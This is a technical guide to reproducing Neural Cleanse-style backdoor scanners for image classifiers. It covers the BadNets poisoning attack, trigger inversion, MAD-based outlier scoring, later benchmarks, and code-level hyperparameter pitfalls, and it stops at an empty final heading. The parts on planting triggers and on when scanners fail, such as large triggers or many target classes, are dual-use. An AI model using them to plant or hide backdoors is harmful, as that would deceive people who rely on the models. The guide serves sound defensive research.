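# Reproducing and Benchmarking Neural Cleanse-Style Backdoor Scanners

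## How a mask-and-pattern scanner reaches its verdict

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, types of traffic sign, or people's names. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that someone trains into the network and that appears only when the picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works as its user expects on pictures without the trigger, but assigns pictures with it to a target class that the attacker chose in advance. Many people use networks that someone else trained, because they outsourced the training or downloaded a finished model, so researchers have built scanners, which are programs that inspect a trained model and output a verdict on whether it contains a backdoor.

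One family of scanners uses trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger by optimization on the model under test. The best-known, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), reconstructs the smallest trigger for every class and flags any class whose trigger is abnormally small. Later methods keep much of this procedure. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), for instance, adds a term to the optimization but still judges a class by the size of its reconstructed mask. Papers usually summarize a scanner's performance by its detection rate, the share of backdoored models that it flags. That rate depends on many small choices, which are easiest to find by following the procedure from the attack to the verdict.

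### The attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the basic attack, which tampers with the training images. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, the attacker picks a target class, such as 4, and a trigger, such as a small white square in the bottom right corner. They stamp the square on a random share of the training images, change the labels of those images to 4, and train the network as usual. The network learns to tell digits apart using the untouched images, and it learns from the stamped ones to output 4 whenever the white square is present, whatever the digit.

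The white square comes from the illustration in Wang and colleagues' paper. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels on digits, and a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on traffic signs. Gu and colleagues also added stamped copies to the training set, whereas Wang and colleagues describe stamping a subset of the existing images. Anyone rebuilding the attack should know which method a paper used, because the two give different poisoning ratios (the share of training images that carry the trigger). Stamped copies equal to 10% of the original set make up about 9.1% of the enlarged set.

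Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because it measures only clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on images without a trigger. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17% above that of an honestly trained network, and in some cases slightly below it. Their attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images classified as the target class, was at least 99.91%. In the traffic-sign version, the networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. One of them also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

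Gu and colleagues also built an "all-to-all" version, in which the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one up. This falls outside the definition that Wang and colleagues use in Neural Cleanse, where a backdoor sends images of any class to the same target class.

### What the operator has

The person running the scanner has the trained model with its weights, a set of correctly labeled clean images, and a GPU or similar hardware. They do not have the poisoned training set, and they do not know whether there is a trigger, what it looks like, or which class it leads to. Neural Cleanse also assumes that the attacker has left most classes without a backdoor. The scanner reaches its verdict by comparing classes with each other, so it needs enough clean ones to establish what a normal class looks like.

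### Searching for one class's trigger

The scanner begins by treating a single class as if it were the target class and searching for the smallest trigger that would force images into it. To do this by gradient descent it needs a formula for "put a trigger on an image" that changes smoothly. Wang and colleagues use a blend:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the image with the trigger on it. Δ is the pattern, an array of colors the same shape as the image. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, shared by all color channels, which sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the image. Where m is 0 the original pixel is unchanged, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. Values in between blend the two. For example, a pixel of brightness 100 under a white pattern (255) with a mask value of 0.2 becomes 0.8 · 100 + 0.2 · 255 = 131.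 An attacker's stamped square is the special case in which every mask value is 0 or 1. The mask is continuous so that an optimizer can change its values in small steps and measure the effect, which it could not do if they were limited to 0 and 1.

The scanner then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The model under test is f, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The class under examination is y_t. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model puts the altered images in class y_t. The second is the L1 norm of the mask (all of its values added together) times the regularization weight λ, which sets how strongly the search prefers a small mask. One mask and one pattern have to serve for all the images at once. That separates the search from an ordinary adversarial attack, which tailors a different change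 to each picture.

The L1 norm sums the mask's values, so ten pixels at 0.1 add as much as one pixel at 1. Wang and colleagues describe it in their overview as a count of pixels, which is not quite right. A reimplementation that thresholds the mask and counts the remaining pixels computes a different statistic. The norm also doesn't depend on color, so at the same mask value, a pixel that the pattern barely changes adds as much as one it turns from black to white.

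Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep more than 99% of images classified as the target class. Because the search pushes every class to near-total success, a reconstructed trigger's success rate does not distinguish a backdoored class from a clean one. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) documents this effect on prompt-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. On these models, Neural Cleanse produced triggers with average success rates between 99.3% and 99.7%, both without a backdoor and under four different attacks. Any signal the method has must therefore come from the size of the mask.

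### Why a backdoor should leave a small mask

The scanner repeats the search for every class, so it produces ten masks for a digit model and 43 for a model that classifies 43 types of traffic sign. If the model has a backdoor, one of these masks should be far smaller than the others.

Suppose the attacker's white square covers 16 pixels. Stamping that square on any image sends it to class 4, so a mask with the value 1 on those 16 pixels already solves the search for class 4, at a cost of 16. The best solution can only be as small or smaller. Class 7 has no such shortcut. There the search has to find a pattern that overrides the features of every other digit, and that should take up much more of the image. Wang and colleagues write this as a chain of inequalities:

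δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i), for every other class i

where δ(all→t) is the smallest change that moves all images into the target class t, and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger.

The "≤" in the chain is more reliable than the "≪". The "≤" follows almost by construction, provided that the trigger works on images of every class. The "≪" rests on the expectation that attackers keep triggers small to escape notice and that clean classes have no small patterns of their own that would have the same effect. *CLIP-Inspector* calls this the method's sparsity assumption. It fails when the trigger is large or when a clean class is unusually easy to reach.

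The inequalities apply to the smallest possible mask, but the scanner only has the mask its optimizer found before stopping. If the search for class 4 stalls on a mask of size 60, the model still has the backdoor, but the mask no longer provides evidence of it.

### Scoring the mask sizes

The scanner now has one mask size per class and checks whether any of them is abnormally low. Neural Cleanse measures the spread of the sizes with the median absolute deviation (MAD), because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation. The MAD is the median of the distances between each mask size and the median mask size.

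Suppose seven classes have mask sizes 16, 58, 60, 61, 64, 66 and 70. The median is 61. The distances from it are 45, 3, 1, 0, 3, 5 and 9, and the MAD is the median of these distances, 3. The outlier at 16 hardly affects it. The standard deviation is about 17, mostly because of that one value, so 16 is only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean.

The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. If mask sizes are normally distributed, this gives the distance in standard deviations. Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within about 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) gives one standard deviation. In the example, the index of the class with the smallest mask is 45 / 4.45, or about 10. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its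 index exceeds 2, a threshold they justify by assuming normally distributed mask sizes.

The scanner flags a class only if its mask is unusually small. The index uses the absolute distance from the median, so a class with an unusually large mask can also score above 2, and the scanner has to discard it. Without this check, it will flag classes because they are hard to attack.

### The repository's example, worked through

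The code that Wang and colleagues released comes with a backdoored traffic-sign model and prints the result of scanning it. Going through all 43 classes takes roughly ten minutes. The printed median is 64.466667, the printed MAD is 13.238736, and the script flags a single class, number 33, whose mask size is 16.117647. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so that mask amounts to about 1.6% of the picture at full strength, against 6.3% for the median class. The index is

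(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

which matches the 3.652 in the output and exceeds 2.

That division has no factor of 1.4826 because the printed MAD already includes it. The raw MAD is 13.238736 / 1.4826, or about 8.9294. The printed median and mask size are both whole multiples of 1/255, as expected if the program stored its masks as 8-bit images. With an odd number of classes, the raw MAD should be such a multiple too. The value 8.9294 is 2277/255 to within rounding, but 13.238736 is not a multiple of 1/255, which supports reading the printed figure as already scaled.

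A reimplementation will apply the scaling constant twice if it copies the printed value into the definition of the anomaly index, and will omit the constant if it follows the paper's first wording, deviation "divided by MAD", and overlooks the sentence about the constant. Library functions can cause either mistake because some return the raw MAD and others the scaled MAD.

| Treatment of the factor | Divisor | Index of class 33 | Real threshold when the code says 2 |
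|---|---|---|---|
| Applied once (correct) | 13.24 | 3.65 | 2.00 |
| Applied twice | 19.63 | 2.46 | 2.97 |
| Left out | 8.93 | 5.41 | 1.35 |

Class 33 stays above 2 in every row, so a reimplementer who checks only the verdict on the sample model will miss the error and carry it into every later experiment. The scanner will miss detections if the factor is applied twice and produce false alarms if it is left out. Reimplementers should therefore check that their code reproduces the value 3.652.

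### Four results that papers call "detection"

An anomaly index above 2 is evidence that something is wrong with the model. Papers often use the word "detection" for more than that. It can mean flagging the model, naming the right target class, recovering the trigger, or removing the backdoor, and a scanner that does one of these may fail at the next.

Strictly defined, a detection rate measures only whether a scanner flags backdoored models, not whether it identifies their target classes. Of their three goals (detecting, identifying and mitigating backdoors), Wang and colleagues put finding the target class under detecting, but their own experiments show that a scanner can flag a model without isolating that class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class and 23 clean ones, leaving an operator with 24 candidates. *Semantic Host-free Trojan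 Attack* (2021) tested Neural Cleanse on triggers that are whole images of some object rather than patches on another picture. The scanner failed to identify the target class, but in some cases it still flagged the model because of a wrong class, which a detection rate would count as a success.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, the organizers' paper on a 2022 competition, lists separate tracks for detection, target label prediction and trigger synthesis. According to the competition's website, entrants in the detection track had to separate backdoored networks from clean ones, while those predicting target labels received only backdoored networks. Under these rules, a target label score measures how well a method names the target class once a model has been correctly flagged as backdoored.

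Recovering the trigger can mean finding a pattern that works or finding the one the attacker used. For their BadNets models, Wang and colleagues more or less did both. The reconstructed trigger sat in the same place as the original and was somewhat smaller, with a mask size of 12.0 against 16 on digits. They also scanned models from the Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons inside the network. In one of these models, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and sat in a different part of the image. The reconstruction still sent nearly all images to the target class. The competition had a different goal. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), its trigger task asked entrants to locate the trigger in the image but not to recover its exact pattern.

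The scanner can also recover a trigger when it fails to flag the infected class. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors in more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, small masks were too common to stand out, so the anomaly index stopped working. The search still reconstructed the right trigger for each of those classes.

Removal depends on how good the reconstruction is. Pruning, one removal method, switches off the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. On the Trojan Attack model with the misplaced reconstruction, Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer, and the reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An operator has only the reconstruction to test with, so they would have concluded that the model was nearly clean. Briefly retraining the model instead on images that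 carried the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels cut the real trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%.

Even a good repair covers only the trigger that the search found. Wang and colleagues put nine white-square triggers, each in a different position, into one traffic-sign model, all with the same target class. A single run found and patched one of them. Three rounds of scanning and patching brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

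## What the original papers measured

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models and a clean counterpart of each. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3 and every clean one stayed below 2, so the threshold of 2 sorted them all correctly. The value of this result depends largely on which models they chose.

### The six backdoored models

Neural Cleanse tested six backdoored models, four of which were built for the paper with the BadNets attack. One of these four reads handwritten digits (MNIST), one recognizes traffic signs (GTSRB), and two recognize faces, with 1,283 people in YouTube Face and 65 in PubFig. Each has a randomly chosen target class and a white square trigger in the bottom right corner that covers roughly 1% of the image. The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack. Both recognize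 2,622 faces, and their triggers cover about 7% of the image.

The table gives trigger and mask sizes as shares of the image, calculated from the mask sizes and image dimensions in the paper.

| Model | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed mask | ASR | Clean classes also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 99.9% | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 97.4% | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 97.2% | 23 |
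| PubFig | 65 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 97.0% | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 6.9% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 7.2% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 0 |

In all six models, the scanner had a very small shortcut to find, since no reconstructed mask covers more than 1.5% of its image. The two Trojan Attack models have larger triggers, but the search found a much smaller substitute in both, so they don't test the scanner on large triggers. Wang and colleagues attribute the substitutes to the attack, which retunes particular neurons and so leaves the model open to many patterns besides the intended one.

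The backdoors were also strong. Wang and colleagues adjusted the poisoning ratio for the four BadNets models until the ASR passed 95%, so the main test included no partly learned backdoors. These four models lost at most 2.62 percentage points of clean accuracy. The Trojan Attack models lost more, scoring 70.8% and 71.4% against 77.2% for the original network. Anyone who still had the original could have noticed that drop without a scanner.

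Both Trojan Attack models come from that same original network, so the six clean counterparts are five different models, with one counted twice.

Wang and colleagues take an index above 3 to mean that the model is infected with a probability of more than 99.7%. That figure is the share of a normal distribution that lies within three standard deviations of its mean, so it describes how rarely a single clean class would fall outside that range if mask sizes were normally distributed. The probability that a model has a backdoor also depends on how many classes the scanner checked and how common backdoored models are.

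Neural Cleanse also reports variations on its main test, in which the scanner had the full training set. When the scanner had only half of the test images instead, all the anomaly indices again fell on the correct side of the threshold. It also flagged all four models with new backdoors in the BadNets tasks, where the trigger was a square of randomly colored pixels instead of a white one. For traffic signs, the paper tried triangle and checkerboard triggers and reports, without figures, that these worked as expected.

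### What six out of six can establish

Six models is a small sample, and an exact binomial confidence interval shows how small. If a scanner's true detection rate is p, it flags six out of six independent backdoored models with probability p⁶. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which a perfect score becomes a 2.5% event:

p⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.54

The result is compatible with any detection rate from about 54% to 100%. For the clean models, the same calculation with a false positive rate q gives

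(1 − q)⁶ = 0.025, so q ≈ 0.46

Zero false alarms on six clean models is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 46%. If only five of the models are distinct, the limit rises to about 52%.

A scanner that catches 70% of backdoored models would still catch six out of six about 12% of the time. One that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear five out of five about 33% of the time. A later evaluation in which Neural Cleanse catches 70% of similar backdoored models is therefore consistent with the original experiment, but not with reading "six out of six" as "nearly always".

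Adding the four models with randomly colored triggers gives ten detections out of ten and raises the lower limit on the detection rate to about 69%. It doesn't change the estimate of the false positive rate, because those runs included no new clean models. Rescanning the same models with fewer images adds nothing to either count.

The interval also assumes that the tested models are a random sample of the models a reader cares about. They were not, because four have the same kind of trigger in the same corner and the other two share a parent model. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so this experiment can't rule out that a scanner could do much worse on other kinds of models.

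### The failures that the paper reports

The first problem Wang and colleagues report is that the scanner flagged clean classes along with the target in YouTube Face and Trojan Square. They argue that this matters little in practice because an operator can patch every flagged class, which lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. That is a reasonable answer for someone who plans to patch the model anyway, but it leaves the target class unidentified.

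The number of falsely flagged classes also depends on how the scan is run. A full scan of YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours on one GPU, so Wang and colleagues devised a faster version. It stops every search after about ten iterations, keeps the 100 classes with the smallest masks, and finishes the search only for those and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This took 1.3 hours. The target class scored 3.92, against 3.91 in the full scan, but the number of clean classes flagged fell from 23 to 9. The published results for the 2,622-class models come from the faster version, so reproducing the headline figures requires it.

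The scanner also misses large triggers, because the reconstructed mask grows with the trigger until it looks like that of a clean class. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in steps from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels on 32×32 images. Detection failed once the square was larger than 14×14, or about 19% of the image. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

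Neural Cleanse attributes the differences in its limits on detectable trigger size to the number of classes. Models with more classes need larger changes to push every image into a clean class, so a larger backdoor trigger can still stand out. The three limits do rise with the number of classes (10, 43 and 1,283), but going from 10 to 43 classes moved the limit by only about one percentage point. The models also differ in image size, architecture and training data, so the experiment is consistent with the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of class count.

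Several backdoors in one model cause a similar problem. Besides the limit of 8 target classes out of 43 on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found limits of 3 out of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. These limits are 19% to 37% of the classes, well below the 50% at which the median mask would belong to a backdoored class. Long before that point, each extra small mask increases the typical distance from the median, so the MAD grows and the index of each target class shrinks.

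Finally, an attacker can train a trigger that works only on images from some classes, which the standard scan is not built to find. Wang and colleagues adapted the scanner to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches instead of 10 on MNIST. They reported success on one MNIST model with a single backdoored pair and left a detailed evaluation to future work.

### Settings missing from the paper

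The attacked models are much easier to rebuild than the scanner. The appendix lists each BadNets model's architecture layer by layer, along with its training settings. The MNIST model, for example, trained for 5 epochs in batches of 32, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. The PubFig model trained for 15 epochs with its first 12 layers frozen, using only clean images for the first 5 epochs. The poisoning ratio is between 10% and 20% in the main text but 10% for all four models in the appendix, and the MNIST training set has 60,000 images in one table but 50,000 in another.

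For the scanner, Wang and colleagues report using Adam again and adjusting λ based on a 99% success target. They run the search "until convergence", but don't give the learning rate, the number of steps, the starting value of λ or a rule for how much to raise or lower it. These appear only in the released code. They state in a footnote that detection is not sensitive to the 99% figure, but give no data.

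The results are also hard to check number by number. The anomaly indices of the twelve comparisons appear as bars in a chart, and YouTube Face is the only headline model with an exact index in the text. A reproducer who gets 2.6 on PubFig knows that this is lower than the original index, which was above 3, but not by how much.

### How two successors tested themselves

Evaluations of two later scanners used Neural Cleanse as their main point of comparison. TABOR, which also reconstructs triggers but scores them differently, first appeared in the preprint *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019). *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger evaluation. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation, which raises the activity of single neurons inside the model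 and checks whether any of them pushes the output toward one class.

| | Backdoored / clean models | Datasets | Attacks | Claimed result | Neural Cleanse in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse | 6 / 5 | MNIST, GTSRB, YouTube Face, PubFig, VGG-Face | BadNets, Trojan Attack | 6 of 6 flagged, no clean model flagged | Run by its own authors |
| Guo and colleagues, TABOR (2020), main test | 100 / 5 | MNIST, GTSRB, ImageNet, LFW, YouTube Face | BadNets | Right class in 100 of 100, no clean model flagged | Run by TABOR's authors: right class in 54 of 100, 2 of 5 clean models flagged |
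| Liu and colleagues, ABS | 177 / 144 | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ImageNet, VGG-Face, Age, USTS | Poisoning with patches, faint perturbations and photo filters; Trojan Attack | "over 90% detection rate for most cases" | Run by ABS's authors at default settings, with all training images, on the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models they trained: 60% to 78% for patches and perturbations, 17% to 33% for photo filters |

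Both comparisons come from papers that introduced a new scanner and also ran Neural Cleanse. Both papers report far lower rates for Neural Cleanse than its own paper suggests. The details of the tests explain part of the gap.

**TABOR.** The preprint describes the models most fully. Guo and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models on GTSRB and 20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, plus one clean model for each dataset. The 20 triggers combine four designs (a square in either of two corners, or the Firefox logo in either of the other two) with five sizes. The sizes run from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels on GTSRB and from 20×20 to 100×100 on ImageNet, so the largest cover nearly a fifth of the image. All the GTSRB models target class 33 and all the ImageNet models target class 1. The test therefore varies the trigger thoroughly but can't show whether some target classes are harder to detect than others.

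Every trigger sits in a corner. Guo and colleagues justify this by arguing that an attacker would avoid covering the main object, and one part of the preprint's search favors triggers that leave the object visible. The tests therefore match the method's assumptions, which is fair as long as nobody extends the result to triggers placed elsewhere.

The 2020 evaluation covers 112 models. The main test has 20 backdoored models and one clean model for each of five datasets, and smaller experiments account for the rest. TABOR identified the right target class in all 100 backdoored models of the main test, but in 11 of them it also flagged clean classes. Neural Cleanse identified the right class in 54, flagged only wrong classes in 3 and missed the other 43. Its 54 successes were 16 of 20 each on MNIST and the face dataset LFW, 15 on YouTube Face, 5 on GTSRB and 2 on ImageNet.

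In another test, Guo and colleagues kept the triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed and replaced only its final scoring step with TABOR's. The number of correct classes rose from 54 to 82, and the false alarms on clean models disappeared. More than half of Neural Cleanse's misses in this test came from comparing mask sizes rather than from the search for triggers.

A perfect score on 100 models is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on six. The exact 95% interval for TABOR's detection rate starts at about 96%, with the same caveat about random samples. But its false positive rate was still measured on only five clean models, so that interval runs from 0% to about 52%. For Neural Cleanse, two false alarms in five give an interval from about 5% to 85%. Neither estimate is precise enough for an operator to know how often the scanner would reject a clean model.

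The traffic-sign results are the hardest to reconcile with the original paper. Wang and colleagues detected white squares up to 14×14 pixels, and their clean traffic-sign model scored below 2. Guo and colleagues used the same network architecture, but when they ran Neural Cleanse, it identified the right class in only a quarter of the backdoored models and flagged the clean one. If they kept the preprint's trigger sizes, all of their triggers were within the range that Wang and colleagues reported as detectable.

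Different settings could account for this. In the preprint, Guo and colleagues mention "optimal hyperparameters manually identified", and the appendix lists TABOR's values in full, with separate sets for small and large images. For Neural Cleanse, it lists only four values of λ that they tried on one traffic-sign model, where the choice made almost no difference. The preprint does not say which models they used to pick TABOR's values, so some of TABOR's advantage may come from tuning on the test models. Chance could also explain the difference, since the two groups trained their own networks and started their searches from different random points.

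The **ABS** test is by far the largest of the original tests. Liu and colleagues trained 170 backdoored models and added 7 released by other researchers. For each pairing of an architecture with CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or GTSRB, they trained 23 backdoored and 20 clean models. Seven of their nine triggers are patches or faint pixel perturbations, and the other two are Instagram filters that change the look of the whole picture. For the patches and filters, they poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data, a much wider range than in Neural Cleanse's own test.

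Liu and colleagues use "detection rate" for two different measurements. For ABS, it is the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers, meaning the share of clean images that a reconstructed trigger sends to the target class. For Neural Cleanse, it is how often the flagged classes include the true target. The rates reported for patches and perturbations on one CIFAR-10 architecture, 98% for ABS and 67% for Neural Cleanse, are therefore not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues say they prefer raw scores because a final verdict depends on further settings. As a result, their main test has no false positive rate, even though it includes 144 clean models.

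ABS appears to separate backdoored models from clean ones well by raw score. On CIFAR-10, triggers reconstructed from backdoored models succeeded on at least 90% of images, while the best trigger from any clean model reached 80%. The clean models with high scores had learned a strong natural shortcut. Their "triggers" resembled deer antlers and made the models classify other animals and vehicles as deer. A threshold between 80% and 90% would work for these models, but someone scanning a single unknown model would have to choose that threshold in advance.

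The ABS results also depend on trigger size. Most of the planted triggers cover about 6% of the image, and Liu and colleagues limited the triggers ABS could reconstruct to 6% as well. When they planted larger triggers on CIFAR-10 and kept that limit, the success rate stayed at 100% for triggers of 10% but dropped to 33% for those of 14%. Raising the limit to match the trigger restored the rate to at least 85%, but an operator does not know the trigger's size.

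A 6% trigger also puts the baseline at a disadvantage. In the same paper, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger of up to 4% on one CIFAR-10 architecture, 40% of those at 6% and none above that. Liu and colleagues write that this agrees with the original paper, which supposedly reported weaker detection beyond 6%. But the limits that Wang and colleagues published there are about three times as large, at 18% on MNIST, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10, and 19% on traffic signs.

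The number of clean images mattered even more. ABS needs one image per class. When Neural Cleanse had the same number, its detection rate for patches and perturbations fell to between 7% and 33% on the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models that Liu and colleagues had trained. Neural Cleanse also missed one of the downloaded models, a backdoored traffic-sign network released by the Neural Cleanse team, when it had one image per class, though it detected the backdoor with the full training set.

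Liu and colleagues tuned the baseline, which many comparisons don't do. On CIFAR-10 they varied the success threshold, the factor that adjusts λ, and the learning rate. On one architecture the best setting raised the detection rate for patches and perturbations from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models judged correctly fell from 100% to 72%. They did this tuning with one image per class, which gives the search the least data. They report no tuning with the full training set, the setting closest to the original experiments.

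They also marked Neural Cleanse as timed out on ImageNet and on the 2,622-class face models, where it had not finished after 96 hours of scanning classes one by one. Wang and colleagues had estimated that a full scan of such face models could take up to 17 days, so they used their shortcut instead. The timeout therefore reflects the full scan's running time, and we can't infer from it what the shortcut would have found.

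## Setting the learning rate, regularization weight and optimization budget

Different search settings may partly explain why two later groups measured lower detection rates than Neural Cleanse reported. Most of these settings appear only in the released code.

The team that released the code warns that it has seen several cases in which an incorrect configuration led to poor detection, and it offers to help users debug. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues call detection insensitive to the 99% success target, but they do not extend that claim to the other settings, so the footnote does not contradict the warning. A user has to supply the model's input size, preprocessing method and number of classes, as well as the learning rate, batch size, images per step, number of steps and starting λ. The team says most of its own search values worked for every model it had tested.

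### The search as the code runs it

In Wang (2018), a single Python class in *visualizer.py* searches for the trigger for one target label. Its defaults include a success target of 99%, batches of 32 images, an L1 penalty on the mask, and a patience of 10, which is how many steps in a row must succeed or fail before λ changes. The learning rate, the number of steps, the number of batches per step and the starting λ have no defaults, so the script that calls the class must supply them. That script can also override the defaults, so a reproducer should copy the values from the script, not from the class.

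The class sets the default factor for changing λ to `1.5,` with a stray comma, which Python reads as a one-item tuple instead of a number. The code then fails with an error when it tries to raise the tuple to a power. Any script that runs must therefore pass its own factor, and the published results may not have used 1.5.

Each "step" in this code loops over several batches and updates the mask and pattern once per batch, so the number of gradient updates per class is the number of steps times the number of batches per step. For example, 1,000 steps of 31 batches make 31,000 updates. After each step, the code averages the success rate and the mask size over the step's batches. It saves the current mask as the best if the average success rate is at least 99% and the average size is the smallest yet.

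The optimizer is Adam, with decay rates of 0.5 and 0.9 in place of the usual 0.9 and 0.999, so it forgets old gradients faster than a library's default Adam. It doesn't change the mask values directly. Each mask value m comes from an unbounded number u through

m = tanh(u) / 2 + 0.5

The search optimizes an unconstrained variable u for each mask pixel and sets the mask value to m = (tanh(u) + 1)/2, ignoring a small rounding correction, which keeps m between 0 and 1. The slope of m with respect to u is 2m(1 − m), which is 0.5 when m is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when m is 0.01, so a pixel that the search has almost switched off comes back slowly.

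The rule for λ looks like this in pseudocode, with the nominal factor of 1.5:

```
λ = 0, good = 0, bad = 0
for each step:
    update mask and pattern once per batch
    success = average success rate over the step

    if success >= 0.99:
        good = good + 1, bad = 0
    else:
        bad = bad + 1, good = 0

    if good == 10:
        if λ == 0:  λ = starting λ
        else:       λ = λ * 1.5
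        good = 0
    if bad == 10:
        λ = λ / 1.84        # 1.5 to the power 1.5
        bad = 0
```

In the real code, unlike in the pseudocode, the step that switches λ on also counts toward the first raise, so that raise can come after nine more steps instead of ten.

The search starts with no penalty on mask size, so it can first find a working mask of any size. The starting λ takes effect only after ten successful steps in a row. If a class never gets ten in a row, λ stays at zero until the end, because lowering λ means dividing it by 1.84, which leaves zero unchanged.

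The code lowers λ by a factor of 1.5 to the power 1.5, or about 1.84, but a comment describes this factor as the square root of the 1.5 used for raising λ, or about 1.22. Once λ has settled, raises and cuts must cancel out. A cut by 1.84 undoes one and a half raises, so the search makes three raises for every two cuts and spends much of its time above the 99% success target. A port written from the comment would cut by 1.22, which undoes only half a raise, so it would make two cuts for every raise, fall short of the target most of the time and save fewer masks.

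Early stopping ends the search before the step limit if λ has both risen and fallen at least once and the best mask has shrunk by less than 1% per step for 20 steps in a row. Because the code compares each step only with the one before it, the search can stop while the mask is still shrinking steadily. For example, a mask that shrinks by 0.5% per step loses almost 10% of its size over those 20 steps.

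### How a badly set search looks in the logs

At every step, the code logs the losses, the success rate, λ, the current mask size and the best mask size so far. These values are enough to recognize most faults. The printed summary shows only about ten steps per class, so a reproducer should save the full log for each class.

If the starting λ is too small, the masks stay large for all classes, including the target class. On the sample traffic-sign model, the median mask size is about 64, so a λ of 0.001 adds a penalty of 0.064. This is large enough to make the optimizer shrink the mask, since the cross-entropy loss is 0.01 for an image that the model puts in the class with 99% probability. With a λ of 0.000001, the penalty is 0.00006 and has little effect. In the log, the success rate is near 100%, λ only rises, and the best mask size is still falling when the steps run out. Early stopping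 can't trigger because λ has never gone down. A larger starting λ or more steps can fix this. Raising λ a thousandfold takes 18 raises, or about 180 steps.

If the starting λ is too large, the success rate drops below 99% as soon as λ switches on. The current mask keeps shrinking, but the code doesn't save it because its success rate is too low, so the best mask is still the one from the early phase without a penalty. In the log, the current size falls far below the best size while the success rate stays under 99% and λ goes down. Undoing a thousandfold error takes 12 cuts, or about 120 steps, and the mask may not recover by then because values near zero hardly respond to the optimizer. Restarting the class with a smaller λ is safer than waiting.

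A search that is too short may stop while the mask is still shrinking, which looks the same in the log as a λ that is too small. It may also never reach 99%, in which case the logged best size stays at infinity, the code returns the last mask without a warning, and the outlier test treats its size like any other. If this happens to the target class, the scanner can miss the backdoor. If it happens to many clean classes, the median comes from unfinished searches. A reproducer should count the classes whose best size is infinite and rerun them with more steps. Doubling the number of steps for all classes is also a good check, because the mask sizes should hardly change if the searches had already finished.

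Adam moves u by roughly the learning rate at each update, as long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Moving a mask value from 0.5 to 0.01 therefore takes about 23 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, but about 2,300 at 0.001. The logged mask size stays close to its starting value when the rate is too low. If the rate is too high, the success rate jumps back and forth across 99%, and each crossing resets one of the two counters to zero, so neither reaches ten and λ stops changing. When λ stays constant for hundreds of steps while the success rate swings around the target, the problem is probably the learning rate, not λ.

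With fewer than 100 clean images, the 99% target effectively requires 100% success, because a single image that is not classified as the target class brings the rate below 99%. One unusual or mislabeled image can then stop λ from rising. If a class's logged success rate stays just under 99%, the reproducer should check which images fail before changing λ.

A wrong preprocessing setting can look like any of these faults. The code blends the trigger into the image at brightness values from 0 to 255, then converts the result to the model's input format, which may be 0 to 1, −1 to 1, or values with the average color subtracted. If a model was trained on values from 0 to 1 and the scanner passes it values up to 255, the search runs on inputs unlike any in the training data. This error doesn't show up in the logs, but running clean images through the scanner's own pipeline with an empty mask and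 comparing the accuracy with the model's known clean accuracy will catch it.

### Settings in other implementations

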